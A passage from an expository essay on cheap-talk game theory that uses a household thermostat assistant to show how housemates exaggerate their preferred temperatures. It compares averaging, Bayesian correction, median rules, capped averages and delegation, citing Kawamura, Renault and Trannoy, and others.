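The surviving share is one minus the sum of the cubed interval lengths, as it was when only Ann was informed. On the warm side, the intervals have lengths ½(1 − ρ), ½(1 − ρ)ρ, ½(1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Their cubes form a geometric series with the sum ⅛(1 − ρ)³/(1 − ρ³). Doubling this for the cool side and cancelling a factor of 1 − ρ gives the share that is lost:

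¼ × (1 − ρ)²/(1 + ρ + ρ²).

Dividing the top and bottom by ρ turns them into ρ + 1/ρ − 2 and ρ + 1/ρ + 1. Since ρ + 1/ρ is 4n − 2, these are 4n − 4 and 4n − 1. The share lost is therefore (n − 1)/(4n − 1), and the surviving share is

3n/(4n − 1).

This is 1 for one person, 6/7 for two and 9/11 for three, and it falls towards ¾ as the group grows. Two buttons have two intervals of length ½, each of which loses ⅛, so they keep exactly 75% for any n. The best equilibrium therefore can't keep less than 75%.

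How little people can say can also be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so two buttons carry one bit per person. In the best equilibrium, a message carries one bit for the side of the scale plus H(ρ)/(1 − ρ) bits for the interval on that side, where H(ρ) is the information in a yes-or-no answer whose chance of being "yes" is ρ. The table gives the results (own arithmetic). The typical miss is the distance between the setting and the best compromise, which is the average of everyone's true taste.

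| People | Surviving share, best equilibrium | Bits per person | Typical miss, best equilibrium | Typical miss, two buttons | Typical miss, no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 1.8 | 0.62 °C | 0.82 °C | 1.63 °C |
| 3 | 82% | 1.5 | 0.57 °C | 0.67 °C | 1.33 °C |
| 6 | 78% | 1.3 | 0.44 °C | 0.47 °C | 0.94 °C |
| 20 | 76% | 1.1 | 0.25 °C | 0.26 °C | 0.52 °C |

An honest report to the nearest half degree would carry four bits. Even Ann and Bob can convey fewer than two, but the lost detail matters less than you would expect from the number of bits lost, because the first bit alone removes three quarters of the variance.

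People can get close to these figures without an infinite vocabulary. In a house of two, the surviving share is 75% with two buttons, 84.0% with three and 85.4% with four, against a maximum of 85.7%. In a house of six, three buttons reach 78.1%, against a maximum of 78.3% (own arithmetic). The choice of equilibrium also matters little, as long as it isn't babbling. It could matter more when only Ann was informed.

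### The same formula from a company's headquarters

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) reached the same mathematics in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, starting from a question about companies. In their model, a firm has two divisions, and only the manager of each knows its local conditions. Each division needs a decision that suits those conditions but also stays close to the other division's decision. Headquarters, which wants the highest total profit, hears cheap-talk reports from both managers and makes both decisions.

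Each manager knows that the headquarters will pull the two decisions together, so he exaggerates how unusual his own conditions are. If the average condition is 0 and his is θ, he would like the headquarters to believe (1 + b)θ, where

b = (2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ).

Here δ is how important it is to keep the two decisions close, relative to suiting them to local conditions. The weight λ is how much the manager cares about his own division's profit, ranging from ½ if he counts both divisions equally to 1 if he counts only his own. Alonso and colleagues found that the intervals grow by 4b times the boundary between them, and that the best equilibrium loses b/(3 + 4b) of the variance.

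With a single thermostat, δ is infinite because Ann's and Bob's settings can't differ. If each cares only about their own comfort, λ is 1, which makes b equal to 1. The formula then gives a loss of 1/7, which agrees with the surviving share of 6/7. In larger groups, a person who expected to be believed would multiply their deviation by n, so b is n − 1 and b/(3 + 4b) is again (n − 1)/(4n − 1). Alonso and colleagues modeled only two senders, so applying their formula to larger groups goes beyond their paper, but Kawamura's equation for the intervals has exactly the form the formula requires.

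In their model, two housemates convey more information if they are kinder. Suppose Ann gives Bob's comfort a quarter of the weight and her own three quarters, and Bob does the same. Then λ is 0.75 and b is 0.5, and they convey 90% of the information, compared with 86% for two self-interested housemates, the least considerate the model allows. If each weighs the other's comfort equally with their own, b is 0 and they can report exact numbers.

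The result also changes if Ann and Bob have separate rooms and radiators, and the only link is that a temperature difference between the rooms bothers them both, for instance because heat leaks through the wall. If that difference matters as much to each of them as their own room being off their preferred temperature, δ is 1, and 90% survives even between self-interested housemates. If it matters a tenth as much, 97% survives (my calculation from their formula). Ann has less reason to exaggerate when the assistant doesn't need to force her room's temperature towards Bob's.

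With separate radiators, Ann and Bob could tell each other their tastes and then each set their own room, without the assistant deciding anything. Alonso and colleagues found that two people in this position always tell each other less than they would tell a neutral headquarters, unless each cares about the other's interests as much as their own. At δ = 1 between self-interested people, 82% of the information survives instead of 90% (own calculation from their formulas). But each person knows their own taste perfectly when setting their own room, and that can outweigh the loss in communication. In their model, letting the two people decide for themselves is better whenever δ is below about 0.19, and at any δ if λ is below 17/28, about 0.61. Otherwise, a sufficiently self-interested pair does better with the headquarters in charge.

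As coordination becomes more important, managers' reports to headquarters become less informative and their reports to each other become more informative, until the two are equally informative. A greater need to coordinate isn't enough reason to let a central assistant decide. The people must also care mostly about their own interests.

### What exaggeration costs, next to disagreement

The surviving share measures information, but people in a house care about comfort. The two measures are equal for an assistant that averages its best estimates.

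Let A be the average of everyone's true taste. For any setting y, the sum of the losses splits into two parts:

sum of losses = (sum of squared distances of the tastes from A) + n(y − A)².

The first part is the loss from giving one temperature to people who want different ones. The assistant can't reduce it, and it averages (n − 1)/12. The second part is the loss from missing the best compromise. With no reports, the assistant sets 0.5, and A has a variance of 1/(12n), so the second part averages 1/12. With full information, it is zero.

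With partial information, the assistant misses A by the average of n estimation errors, one for each person. The errors are independent, and each has the variance that remains after a report, (1 − S)/12, where S is the surviving share. Their average has a variance of (1 − S)/(12n), so the second part is (1 − S)/12. The reports therefore capture a share S of the 1/12 that full information is worth (own arithmetic). This assumes that the assistant corrects each report for exaggeration and then averages. An assistant that handled the reports badly would capture less.

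For Ann and Bob, the expected loss per person is 0.083 under babbling, 0.052 with two buttons, 0.048 in the best equilibrium, and 0.042 if both told the truth.

Most of the remaining discomfort comes from disagreement rather than exaggeration. In the best equilibrium, exaggeration adds (n − 1)/(12(4n − 1)) to the total loss, which is 1/(4n − 1) of the loss from disagreement. That fraction is one seventh for two people (0.012 against 0.083) and one twenty-third for six (0.018 against 0.417). Two buttons add 1/48, about 0.021, for any group size. If six housemates were already using the best equilibrium, a perfect lie detector would reduce their total loss by only about 4% (own arithmetic).

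This comparison is worth making before anyone designs an elaborate way to get people to tell the truth. Full information is worth 1/12 in total, no matter how many people live in the house, so each person's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. Kawamura makes the related point that when many people draw their tastes independently from a known range, the average is almost certain to be close to 0.5, so an assistant that asks nobody anything will be nearly right. In the table, twenty people who say nothing still get within about half a degree of the best compromise. This requires the assistant to know in advance how tastes are spread. It usually won't know this for an unfamiliar group, so asking is worth much more there.

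### How far the 75% depends on the spread of tastes

The 75% figure for two buttons assumes that every taste from 16 to 24 °C is equally likely. If tastes follow a bell curve that fits on the scale, the two buttons still work with the cut at the middle, but they keep only 2/π of the variance, about 64%. More people are then near the middle, where "warmer" overstates what they want, and the few at the edges are further from the rest. If half the house has tastes between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1, two buttons keep 98% (own arithmetic). An assistant serving a sharply divided group can therefore learn nearly everything with one question, although such a group also has the most disagreement left over.

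Kawamura showed that a two-message equilibrium exists much more generally, provided that every taste on the scale is possible and one more vote for "warmer" always raises the setting. Someone with a taste of 0 would rather be placed in the cooler group, and someone with a taste of 1 would rather be placed in the warmer group. As the line dividing the groups moves gradually from 0 to 1, the preference of the person on the line also changes gradually, so at some point that person doesn't mind which message they send. The equilibrium puts the line there.

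When tastes are spread unevenly, the cut between the buttons isn't in the middle of the scale. Suppose warm tastes are more common than cool ones, with the chance of a taste proportional to its value on the scale. The average taste is then 0.667, or 21.3 °C. In a house of two, the cut must be at about 0.651, or 21.2 °C, and the buttons preserve 72% of the variance in tastes. In larger groups, the cut moves closer to the average taste (own arithmetic).

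If a designer kept the question "warmer or cooler than 20 °C?" in such a house, people would give false answers. If the assistant took the answers literally, Ann's "warmer" would lead to 0.722 on average and her "cooler" to 0.5, so she would press "cooler" whenever her taste was below 0.611. Someone who wanted 20.5 °C would ask for a temperature below 20 °C, because Bob would probably be asking for more heat.

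## Adjusting the result for question format, outside interests, unfamiliar groups and open discussion

The right cutoff between two buttons depends on how tastes are spread, whether anyone has an outside interest in the answer, and whether anyone has already spoken. Many apps offer a five-point scale instead of two buttons, and the assistant has to adjust for that as well.

### Reading a five-point scale

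Suppose each housemate picks one of "much cooler", "a bit cooler", "leave it", "a bit warmer" and "much warmer". Kawamura solved his equation for this case, with questionnaires that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" in mind. With n people in the house and D = 16n² − 12n + 1, the four dividing lines are at

(8n² − 8n + 1)/D, (8n² − 6n)/D, (8n² − 6n + 1)/D and (8n² − 4n)/D.

For Ann and Bob, D is 41 and the lines are at 17/41, 20/41, 21/41 and 24/41. The 34/41 of people (83%) below the lowest line or above the highest give an extreme answer. In a house of six, the share is 482/505, about 95%. The table shows the middle answer and the warm half of the scale, which the cool half mirrors (own arithmetic).

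| Answer | House of two: share of people | House of two: average taste | House of six: share of people | House of six: average taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave it" | 2.4% | 20.0 °C | 0.2% | 20.0 °C |
| "A bit warmer" | 7.3% | 20.4 °C | 2.2% | 20.1 °C |
| "Much warmer" | 41.5% | 22.3 °C | 47.7% | 22.1 °C |

In the model, residents' preferred temperatures are spread evenly from 16 to 24 °C. But hardly any of the answers from many six-person houses would be near the middle, so someone reading them might conclude that residents had split into two camps.

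Kawamura notes that with four or more options, the assistant has to adjust the weight it gives each answer. The usual scoring from 1 to 5 puts "much warmer" twice as far from the middle as "a bit warmer". In equilibrium, it should be 4n − 2 times as far for n people, or 6 times for two people and 22 times for six (own arithmetic).

People exaggerate when an assistant takes their answers literally. If it scores the answers as 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 and averages them, 62.5% of people in a two-person household do best by giving an extreme answer, as do 87.5% in a six-person household. Once the assistant discounts extreme answers, people with weaker preferences start giving them too. Neither side gains by adjusting further once the shares reach 83% and 95% respectively (own arithmetic).

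In both the two-person and six-person houses, offering five possible answers preserves practically all the information that any number of options could. That is 11 percentage points more than two options preserve in the house of two, but only 3 more in the house of six (own arithmetic). In his note on customer reviews, Kawamura advises readers to discount extreme answers less when few people respond, and to consider ignoring intensity and just counting how many people are on each side when many do.

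Real people may not exaggerate by the amount the equation requires. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a laboratory game in which two senders with private preferences reported to one receiver. The senders exaggerated consistently, but the amount varied less with their private information than theory predicts. An assistant would do better to estimate its weights from a house's own record than to take 6 or 22 from the formula.

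### A housemate with something else at stake

Suppose Ann grows chilli plants in the living room, so she wants it warmer than her comfort requires by an amount b. Everyone knows about the plants, and the household has told the assistant to consider only comfort. Kawamura's example of such an outside interest is a scientist on an emissions committee who takes donations from a maker of low-emission cars.

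Let a be the temperature Ann would choose for comfort alone. If the assistant believes her when she reports it, the setting is on average a/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ½. She wants a + b. The two are equal when

a = ½ − bn/(n − 1).

Ann has no reason to lie at this point, and Kawamura calls a person there the "agreement type". Without the plants, the point is at ½.

In a house of six with b = 0.15 (1.2 °C), the point moves to 0.32, or 18.6 °C. With that taste, Ann would be comfortable at 18.6 °C, but the plants make her want 19.8 °C, which is also what an honest report produces on average. She wants to overstate a taste above that point and understate one below it. There can again be infinitely many intervals, but they now crowd around 0.32, and the outermost lines are at 0.305 and 0.351. Ann's reports keep about 70% of the information, compared with 78% without the plants (own arithmetic).

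With only two buttons, the cut between them moves to ½ − 2bn/(2n − 1), which is 0.336, or 18.7 °C. If the assistant doesn't know about the plants and leaves the cut at 20 °C, Ann presses "warmer" whenever her comfort taste is above 18.8 °C. The assistant then estimates her average taste as 22 °C, but it is 21.4 °C (own arithmetic).

The cut between two messages has to stay on the scale, so two messages are possible only if b is at most ½ − 1/(4n), which is 0.458 for six people. With b = 0.42 (3.4 °C), the agreement point is just below the bottom of the scale, so Ann always wants to push the setting up. At most two messages are possible, with the cut at 0.042. She says "cooler" only when her comfort taste is below 16.3 °C, and the assistant can take that almost literally. Otherwise she says "warmer", from which the assistant learns very little. Only about 12% of the information gets through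 (own arithmetic).

If Ann lived alone with an assistant that ignored her plants, she could only babble, because b = 0.42 is above the limit of ¼ for n = 1. Sharing the house makes her more believable. When she doesn't need much heat herself, she has a reason to overstate her taste for it because of the plants and a reason to understate it because of the five other people, and the two partly cancel out.

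Kawamura (2007) uses the same effect to explain how anonymous messages can be more informative. Suppose a landlord's assistant controls two tenants' radiators, and the landlord wants each room 0.3 (2.4 °C) cooler than its tenant does. If the assistant knows who sent each message, it can learn nothing and sets both rooms to 20 °C. If the messages are anonymous, it has to choose one temperature for both rooms. Two messages then become believable, and the landlord's expected loss falls by 13.5%. With a disagreement of only 0.1, anonymity makes the landlord worse off, because named messages cut the loss by 63% and anonymous ones by at most 39% (own arithmetic).

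### Groups the assistant doesn't know

An assistant newly installed in a house doesn't know whether the people there tend to like the cold. Kawamura models this by assuming that each group's tastes are spread evenly over its own range. The range can be up to half the scale wide and can lie anywhere that includes 0.5. Neither the assistant nor the housemates know where it lies or how wide it is.

Ann's own taste is now a clue to everyone else's. If hers is a, she expects the others' tastes to average ¼ + a/2, halfway between her taste and the middle of the scale. Suppose the assistant believes every number. Ann wants

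r/n + ((n − 1)/n)(¼ + a/2) = a,

and her best report is r = ½ + ((n + 1)/2)(a − ½). She multiplies her distance from the middle by (n + 1)/2 instead of n, because she expects the others to pull the setting partly her way. With a taste of 0.6 she reports 0.65 in a house of two and 0.85 in a house of six. In the baseline model she would report 0.7 and 1.

Her best report equals her taste only at 0.5, so full revelation fails here too. Kawamura proved that two buttons with a cut at 0.5 still work for a group of any size. He couldn't work out equilibria with more messages, because the assistant has to infer the whole range of tastes from grouped answers.

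The assistant must also interpret each press in light of the others. If k of n people press "cooler", then under Kawamura's formulas the average taste of those who pressed "warmer" is (5n − k + 9)/(8n + 16). In a house of six that splits evenly, this is 0.56, or 20.5 °C. If all six press "warmer", it rises to 0.61, and the assistant sets 20.9 °C. In the baseline house, where the assistant knows that tastes cover the whole scale, it would set 22 °C after six presses of "warmer".

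Reports matter most in such groups because the whole group may lean one way, and adding people then no longer brings the average close to 0.5. An assistant that sets 20 °C without asking anyone typically misses by at least 0.67 °C, whatever the group's size. Full information is worth (n + 1)/2 times as much as it would be if tastes were independent but varied just as much from person to person, which is 3.5 times as much for six people and 10.5 times for twenty. Two buttons capture ¾ × (n + 1)/(n + 2) of the gain from full information, which is 56% for two people, 66% for six and 72% for twenty (own arithmetic). The share never exceeds 75% because the count shows how many people are on each side but not how far their tastes extend.

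In a large population, the assistant can also choose how many people to ask. *Eliciting information from a large population* (Kawamura, 2013) studies a decision maker who surveys a random sample. Each extra respondent adds an answer but gives everyone more reason to exaggerate. Kawamura found that a decision maker who knows less beforehand may prefer a smaller sample. An assistant for a hall of 300 students might therefore learn more by talking with a few of them than by sending a form to all, although that depends on how much detail the smaller group would reveal honestly.

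Morgan and Stocken (2008), in *Information Aggregation in Polls*, are more optimistic about small samples. In their model, a policymaker polls constituents who differ in information as well as ideology, and full honesty is an equilibrium in a small poll but not in a large one. This probably differs from Kawamura's result because each answer is evidence about a fact that matters to everyone, so a false answer in a small poll can move the policy further than the liar wants. In a large poll, the policymaker can still learn everything in an equilibrium where centrists answer truthfully and extremists don't. Morgan and Stocken also show that standard polling statistics, which ignore strategic answers, are biased and misstate the margin of error, and they construct estimators that correct for these answers.

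Petitions and non-binding votes raise a similar problem. Suppose the hall's manager asks students whether a new boiler would be worth the money, and he is keener on it than they are. *Learning from Strategic Sources* (Kailin Chen, 2023) starts from earlier models in which the two sides would agree if they knew the facts. Those models predict that large groups answer almost completely honestly when the conflict is below a threshold, and that their answers carry no information when it is above. Chen adds a case in which the manager wants the boiler and the students don't, even when both know the facts. If the conflict is moderate and the group large enough, even a tiny probability of this case makes the students' answers uninformative. If the conflict is small, some information survives, but the total stays limited however many students vote.

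Noise can also make such votes uninformative. *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) models protests that some activists would join whatever the facts were. When the number of activists is very uncertain, only babbling is possible. Below a threshold of uncertainty, turnout suddenly becomes informative. Both papers concern people with partial knowledge of a shared fact, so they apply more directly to questions about boilers than to questions about preferred temperatures.

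### When the last speaker has heard the others

So far nobody has seen anyone else's message. In a group chat, Ann writes first and Bob reads her message before answering. Suppose the assistant offers two words and estimates Ann's taste at m from her message. Bob now knows that his report will be averaged with m.

Let c be Bob's cut. If he says "cooler", the assistant estimates his taste at c/2 and sets (m + c/2)/2. If he says "warmer", it estimates (c + 1)/2 and sets (m + (c + 1)/2)/2. At the cut he is indifferent, so c is halfway between the two settings:

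c = m/2 + (2c + 1)/8.

Multiplying by 8 gives 6c = 4m + 1, so

c = (4m + 1)/6.

If Ann has said "warmer", m is 0.75 and Bob's cut is 0.667, or 21.3 °C. If she has said "cooler", his cut is 0.333, or 18.7 °C (own arithmetic).

Bob might like 21 °C and still ask for it cooler to counter what Ann has already said. An assistant that took his "cooler" to mean below 20 °C would be wrong about him. If it tracks the order of the messages, it can interpret him correctly, but his two words still keep only 67% of the information instead of 75%. Ann's keep 75%, because her cut stays at 0.5 by symmetry. Together they capture 71% of the gain from full information, and the typical miss rises from 0.82 to 0.88 °C.

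If Bob can use more words, his most precise ones move to m, the point where the assistant places Ann. If he tells the truth and is believed, the setting is (m + his taste)/2, which is what he wants only if his taste is m. So the assistant can believe him when he says "about the same as Ann". Even with infinitely many words, he keeps only 75% when m is 0.75, compared with 86% if he hadn't heard her. Ann also gains a new reason to exaggerate, because the further from the middle the assistant places her, the less Bob can convey and the less uncertain the setting is to her (own arithmetic).

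In a larger chat, let M be the assistant's average estimate for everyone who has already spoken. The last of n speakers has a cut at (4(n − 1)M + 1)/(4n − 2). In a house of six with M = 0.65, the cut is 0.636, or 21.1 °C. As the group grows, the cut approaches M, so the last person's answer reveals only whether they want it warmer or cooler than the others seem to (own arithmetic). Asking each housemate privately keeps every cut at 0.5 and doesn't make the assistant worse off, provided they don't compare answers first.

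Economists who study the order of speaking have mostly modelled experts, who differ in knowledge, reliability or bias, rather than people who each know only their own taste. Their results don't all favor private reports. In Evans and Reiche's *Sequential Communication*, a decision maker with three options hears one biased and one unbiased expert, and always does best when they speak in turn and in public. Sometimes the unbiased expert should go first, to silence him. *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts* (Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura, 2025) considers a platform that orders messages for a reader who must spend effort on each one. The best order is partly random, so the most reliable senders don't always come first. Chen finds cases in which a decision maker would learn something from people who can't communicate with each other, but ignores the same people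 once they have pooled their knowledge.

Speakers may also care how they look. In *Information Aggregation in Debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) studied committee members who each want to seem well informed. Members may suppress what they know and follow earlier speakers, and a committee of abler experts can do this more and decide worse. Choosing the speaking order well helps but doesn't solve the problem, and the common rule of having the least expert speak first isn't always best. In the chat, Bob exaggerates how far his preferred temperature is from Ann's, but if the assistant asks whether the boiler sounds faulty and Ann has just said it doesn't, he may keep his doubts to himself.

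## Choosing how the assistant turns reports into a decision

Once everyone has answered, the assistant can average the answers unadjusted, correct them for exaggeration, or follow a rule it published before anyone spoke. Kawamura's results assume it corrects for exaggeration. The other two methods are easier to explain to a housemate, and researchers have studied both.

The comparison keeps the earlier assumptions that tastes are independent and evenly spread and that losses are squared. Under these assumptions, full information is worth 1/12 in total, and a rule's captured gain is the share of that 1/12 it achieves.

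### Averaging what people say

A literal assistant averages the numbers it hears, and each person's best reply is the one worked out earlier, ½ + n(taste − ½), cut off at 0 and 1. Let d be a taste's distance from ½. Someone with a d of at most 1/(2n) overstates it by (n − 1)d, and everyone else reports an end of the scale and overstates it by ½ − d. Averaging the squares over all tastes gives

2 × [(n − 1)²/(24n³) + (n − 1)³/(24n³)] = (n − 1)²/(12n²).

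The errors are independent and average zero, so the total loss from missing the best compromise is also (n − 1)²/(12n²). Dividing by 1/12 gives the share lost, and the captured gain is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)².

That is 75% for two people, 56% for three and 36% for five, and it tends to zero as the group grows (own arithmetic).

Most of the damage comes from people who exaggerate in the same direction without knowing it. Suppose three housemates all want 21.6 °C, or 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the assistant averages their requests. Each expects the other two to average 20 °C, so each asks for the maximum, and the assistant sets 24 °C, which is warmer than any of them wanted.

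In a large group this does little harm as long as tastes are evenly spread, because the average is close to 20 °C anyway. With 21 people the literal assistant typically misses by 0.48 °C, against 0.50 °C for one that asks nobody. Uneven tastes are worse. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, proved that when each person has a tiny share of the vote and knows only their own taste, almost everyone reports 0 or 1. The setting y then approaches the solution of

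y = 1 − F(y),

where F(y) is the share of people whose taste is below y. The people who want more than y all report 1, everybody else reports 0, and the average is the share who reported 1.

In the warm-leaning group from earlier, the chance of a taste is proportional to its value, so F(y) is y² and y is 0.618, or 20.9 °C. The average taste is 21.3 °C, and adding people doesn't shrink this gap. With enough people, an assistant that knew how tastes were spread would do better by asking nobody than by averaging the replies (own arithmetic).

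France has used a similar rule to divide a training tax. Firms must pay the tax but can choose which schools and colleges receive it, so the division of the money is an average of the firms' wishes, weighted by what they pay. Renault and Trannoy note that firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. The theory predicts this, although small firms might also do it to avoid paperwork.

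### Housemates who know each other's tastes

After a year in the same house, Ann may know the others' tastes well. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, solved the averaging game for that case. Given the others' reports, each person picks the number that brings the average as close as possible to their own taste. Only one outcome leaves nobody wanting to change their report. With equal weights, it is the median of the combined list of the n tastes and the n − 1 fixed points 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n.

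Suppose three housemates want 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With the fixed points 1/3 and 2/3 added, the five numbers in order are 0.1, 0.2, 0.333, 0.667 and 0.9. The setting is the middle one, 0.333, or 18.7 °C, while the average taste is 0.4, or 19.2 °C. The housemates report 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.333. The two who prefer it cooler would like a lower setting but can't report less than 0, and the third can't report more than 1. Renault and Trannoy cite a proof that no group can change its reports in a way that benefits all its members.

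The three people who wanted 21.6 °C now get 21.6 °C, because each can see that the others' reports already move the average toward it. Over all possible houses of three, averaging captures 78% of the gain when people know each other's tastes and 56% when they don't. In a house of five, it captures 76% and 36% (own arithmetic). So a literal assistant is a better choice for old friends than for strangers, though the risk of manipulation might suggest the opposite.

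There is also a limit to how much strategic reports can distort the average. Renault and Trannoy show that in a large group with an average taste of μ, the outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. For μ = ½ the range is 0.29 to 0.71, or 18.3 to 21.7 °C. The outcome reaches the upper end when 29% of people want 16 °C and 71% want 21.7 °C. The second group gets exactly what it wants because its members can exaggerate as much as they need to, while the people who want 16 °C can't exaggerate at all.

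### Correcting for exaggeration

The Bayesian assistant captures the surviving share of the taste information, which is 3n/(4n − 1) in the best equilibrium and 75% with two buttons. In any house of more than two strangers, that is far better than taking their numbers literally. But the result depends on what the assistant knows about the people and what they know about the assistant.

Suppose the assistant has two buttons and assumes tastes run from 16 to 24 °C, when they really run from 18 to 22 °C. By symmetry, people still press the button for their true side of 20 °C. But the assistant assumes that people who press "warmer" want 22 °C on average, when they want 21 °C. Its captured gain is zero, and if tastes are narrower still, it does worse than an assistant that ignores everyone (own arithmetic). If it had assumed the right range, the same button presses would have given a captured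 gain of 75%.

The housemates also have to expect the correction. An assistant might accept exact numbers and divide each one's distance from 20 °C by n, assuming that people have multiplied it by n. If they were honest, this moves every preference towards 20 °C and captures 1 − ((n − 1)/n)² of the gain, the same share that the literal assistant captures when people exaggerate (own arithmetic).

Adjusting people's reports is also awkward to explain to them. In a house of five, someone who types 21.6 °C would learn that the assistant had treated it as 20.3 °C. If she was telling the truth, she would be annoyed and would type 24 °C next time.

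### Publishing a median rule

Suppose instead that the assistant announces in advance that it will set the middle report, whatever it later thinks of the people who sent the others. Ann can't gain by lying. If she reports truthfully and the setting is warmer than she likes, her report is below the middle one. Lowering it further changes nothing, and raising it can only leave the setting alone or make it warmer. The same argument applies if the setting is too cool, and if her report is the middle one, she already has her favourite. She doesn't need to know anything about the others, and her losses don't need to be squared. She only needs to have one favourite temperature and like other temperatures less the further they are from it on either side, so the argument covers the housemate who hardly notices anything between 18 and 22 °C but can't sleep above 23.

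The median ignores how far away the other people are, though, and this is expensive. For an odd number of people with evenly spread tastes, the median has a variance of 1/(4(n + 2)), the average has a variance of 1/(12n), and their covariance is (n + 1)/(8n(n + 2)). The mean squared distance between them is therefore

1/(4(n + 2)) + 1/(12n) − (n + 1)/(4n(n + 2)) = (n − 1)/(12n(n + 2)).

Multiplying by n gives the total loss, and the share of the gain captured is 3/(n + 2). That is 60% for three people and 43% for five (own arithmetic), much less than two buttons achieve.

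Adding fixed reports gives the assistant more rules that keep honesty best. Suppose it considers only people's favourite settings, treats everyone alike and never picks a setting when another would be better for everyone. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980, in a theorem that Renault and Trannoy restate, that honesty is then always best exactly when the rule is the median of the n reports and n − 1 numbers chosen in advance. You can think of these numbers as the votes of imaginary housemates who never change their minds.

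The assistant can choose the fixed reports to suit the group. A fixed report at p decides the setting when exactly k real people want more than p and the other n − k want less. If tastes are evenly spread, the k people average (1 + p)/2 and the rest average p/2, so the average taste is p/2 + k/(2n). The best p equals that average, so p = k/n. In a house of five, the imaginary housemates' fixed reports should be 17.6, 19.2, 20.8 and 22.4 °C.

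These are the same fixed points that appeared in the averaging game. So the best rule of this kind gives honest people the same setting that a literal assistant gives to people who know each other's tastes and exaggerate as much as they like. It achieves 75% of the gain for two people, 78% for three and 76% for five, and approaches 75% in large groups (own arithmetic). Renault and Trannoy note that a formula from strategic play rarely coincides with one from the theory of good rules.

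*Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) covers a setting with linear payoffs and no payments, where non-random rules that make honesty always best are equivalent to medians of this sort. The paper uses this equivalence to find the best rule for a planner who maximizes the sum of payoffs.

### What a promise is worth

The best binding rule can't be worse than the best cheap talk, because the assistant could always adopt a rule that picks the setting it would choose after each combination of messages in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The housemates would face the same consequences and talk in the same way. But a bad rule can be worse than cheap talk. In a house of three, the plain median captures 60%, while cheap talk could capture 82%.

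It can also do strictly better than cheap talk. Suppose it promises to average the reports but accepts only numbers within k of the middle, so people who want to report something more extreme have to stop at the limit. Working through the same integrals as for the literal assistant, the best limit is k = n/(2(2n − 1)), and the captured gain is

1 − ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))².

By my own arithmetic, that is 89% for two people and 84% for three, compared with 86% and 82% for the best cheap talk. For Ann and Bob, the dial runs from 17.3 to 22.7 °C.

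The promise matters in the middle of the dial. If Ann's taste is 0.6, she asks for 0.7, and the assistant can work out that her taste is 0.6. Without a promise it would use 0.6, and exact numbers would stop being believable, as they did for Sally. With the promise it uses 0.7. The assistant needs no promise to keep the limit, because the people who stop at 0.833 have tastes that average 0.833.

Rosar (2015), in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, found the same ranking much more generally. When the committee's private information is uniformly distributed and the planner chooses well which reports to allow, the average beats the median for any number of people. This also holds when people's information bears on each other's payoffs, and for a wide class of other distributions when the group is large.

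The capped average's performance depends on Ann not knowing what Bob wants. If they know each other's tastes exactly, they can play the averaging game again within the limits, and the captured gain for two people falls from 89% to about 74% (own arithmetic). Under the median rule, the gain stays at 75% whatever they know.

For two people who can't rely on any promise from the assistant, Carrasco and Fuchs (2008), in *Dividing and Discarding*, propose asking both whether they want more or less than the midpoint of the scale. If they disagree, the assistant sets the midpoint. If they agree, it discards the half that neither wants and asks again about what remains. With Ann at 20.8 °C and Bob at 23.2 °C, both say "warmer than 20", then they disagree about 22, so the assistant sets 22 °C, which happens to be the exact average. The assistant has no reason to break this rule, because when one person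 is in the lower half of the remaining range and the other is in the upper half, the midpoint is its best guess of the average.

Let L be the procedure's expected squared miss. Half the time the two disagree immediately, and the expected squared miss is 1/96. Otherwise the game restarts on a scale half as long, where squared misses are a quarter of the size. So L = 1/192 + L/8, which gives L = 1/168 and a captured gain of 6/7, the same as the best single round of cheap talk. Carrasco and Fuchs claim that no rule whose setting never falls when someone's taste rises can do better. The capped average is such a rule and captures 8/9, so that claim can't be right as it stands. The procedure is still attractive because each housemate only has to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

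When people are voting on facts, a promise can also be too strong. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* (Heese, 2026) considers a large group whose members each have a little evidence about whether a policy is worthwhile. The result of their yes-or-no vote limits what a decision maker may choose. Suppose a hall manager promises to buy only a small boiler unless 85% of students vote for a big one. If a big boiler is the right choice but only 60% of students have evidence for it, the manager can learn this from honest votes, but her promise prevents her from buying it. With no promise, the students may vote in ways that reveal nothing about their evidence.

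Heese finds that the decision maker does best in the worst case when the vote controls very little. For example, voters might be able to block the largest option while she decides everything else. Their votes still affect the outcome, so they still carry information, but a misjudged vote can rule out only one option. If the options are close together, she loses little by taking the next largest. His baseline model assumes that everyone would agree once they knew the facts, so it fits the boiler example better than the thermostat example.

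### Letting one person decide

Sometimes the simplest way to use what Ann knows is to let her decide, which economists call delegation. In the version Bengt Holmström studied in the 1980s, a decision maker chooses a set of permitted options and lets the informed person pick among them. Wouter Dessein compared delegation with cheap talk in 2002.

When only Ann knows how cold the house gets and she wants it b cooler than the best compromise, letting her control the dial makes the setting miss by exactly b. By the earlier formula, the expected squared miss after cheap talk is above b² even when several messages are possible. So if Ann can say anything believable, the assistant does better to let her decide. At b = 0.1, the setting then misses by 0.8 °C instead of 1.4 °C. A minimum setting of 2b, here 17.6 °C, stops her from going too low on the mildest days and cuts the typical miss to 0.74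 °C (own arithmetic). Dessein similarly finds that delegation beats communication unless the two sides' interests are too far apart relative to the uncertainty.

Delegation suits people who know facts that the others lack, but the advice reverses when each housemate knows only their own taste. If Ann picks her favourite temperature in a house of n people, the captured gain is 2 − n. That is zero for two people and −1 for three, so in a house of three, letting her choose doubles the avoidable loss compared with leaving the dial at 20 °C (own arithmetic).

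### The rules side by side

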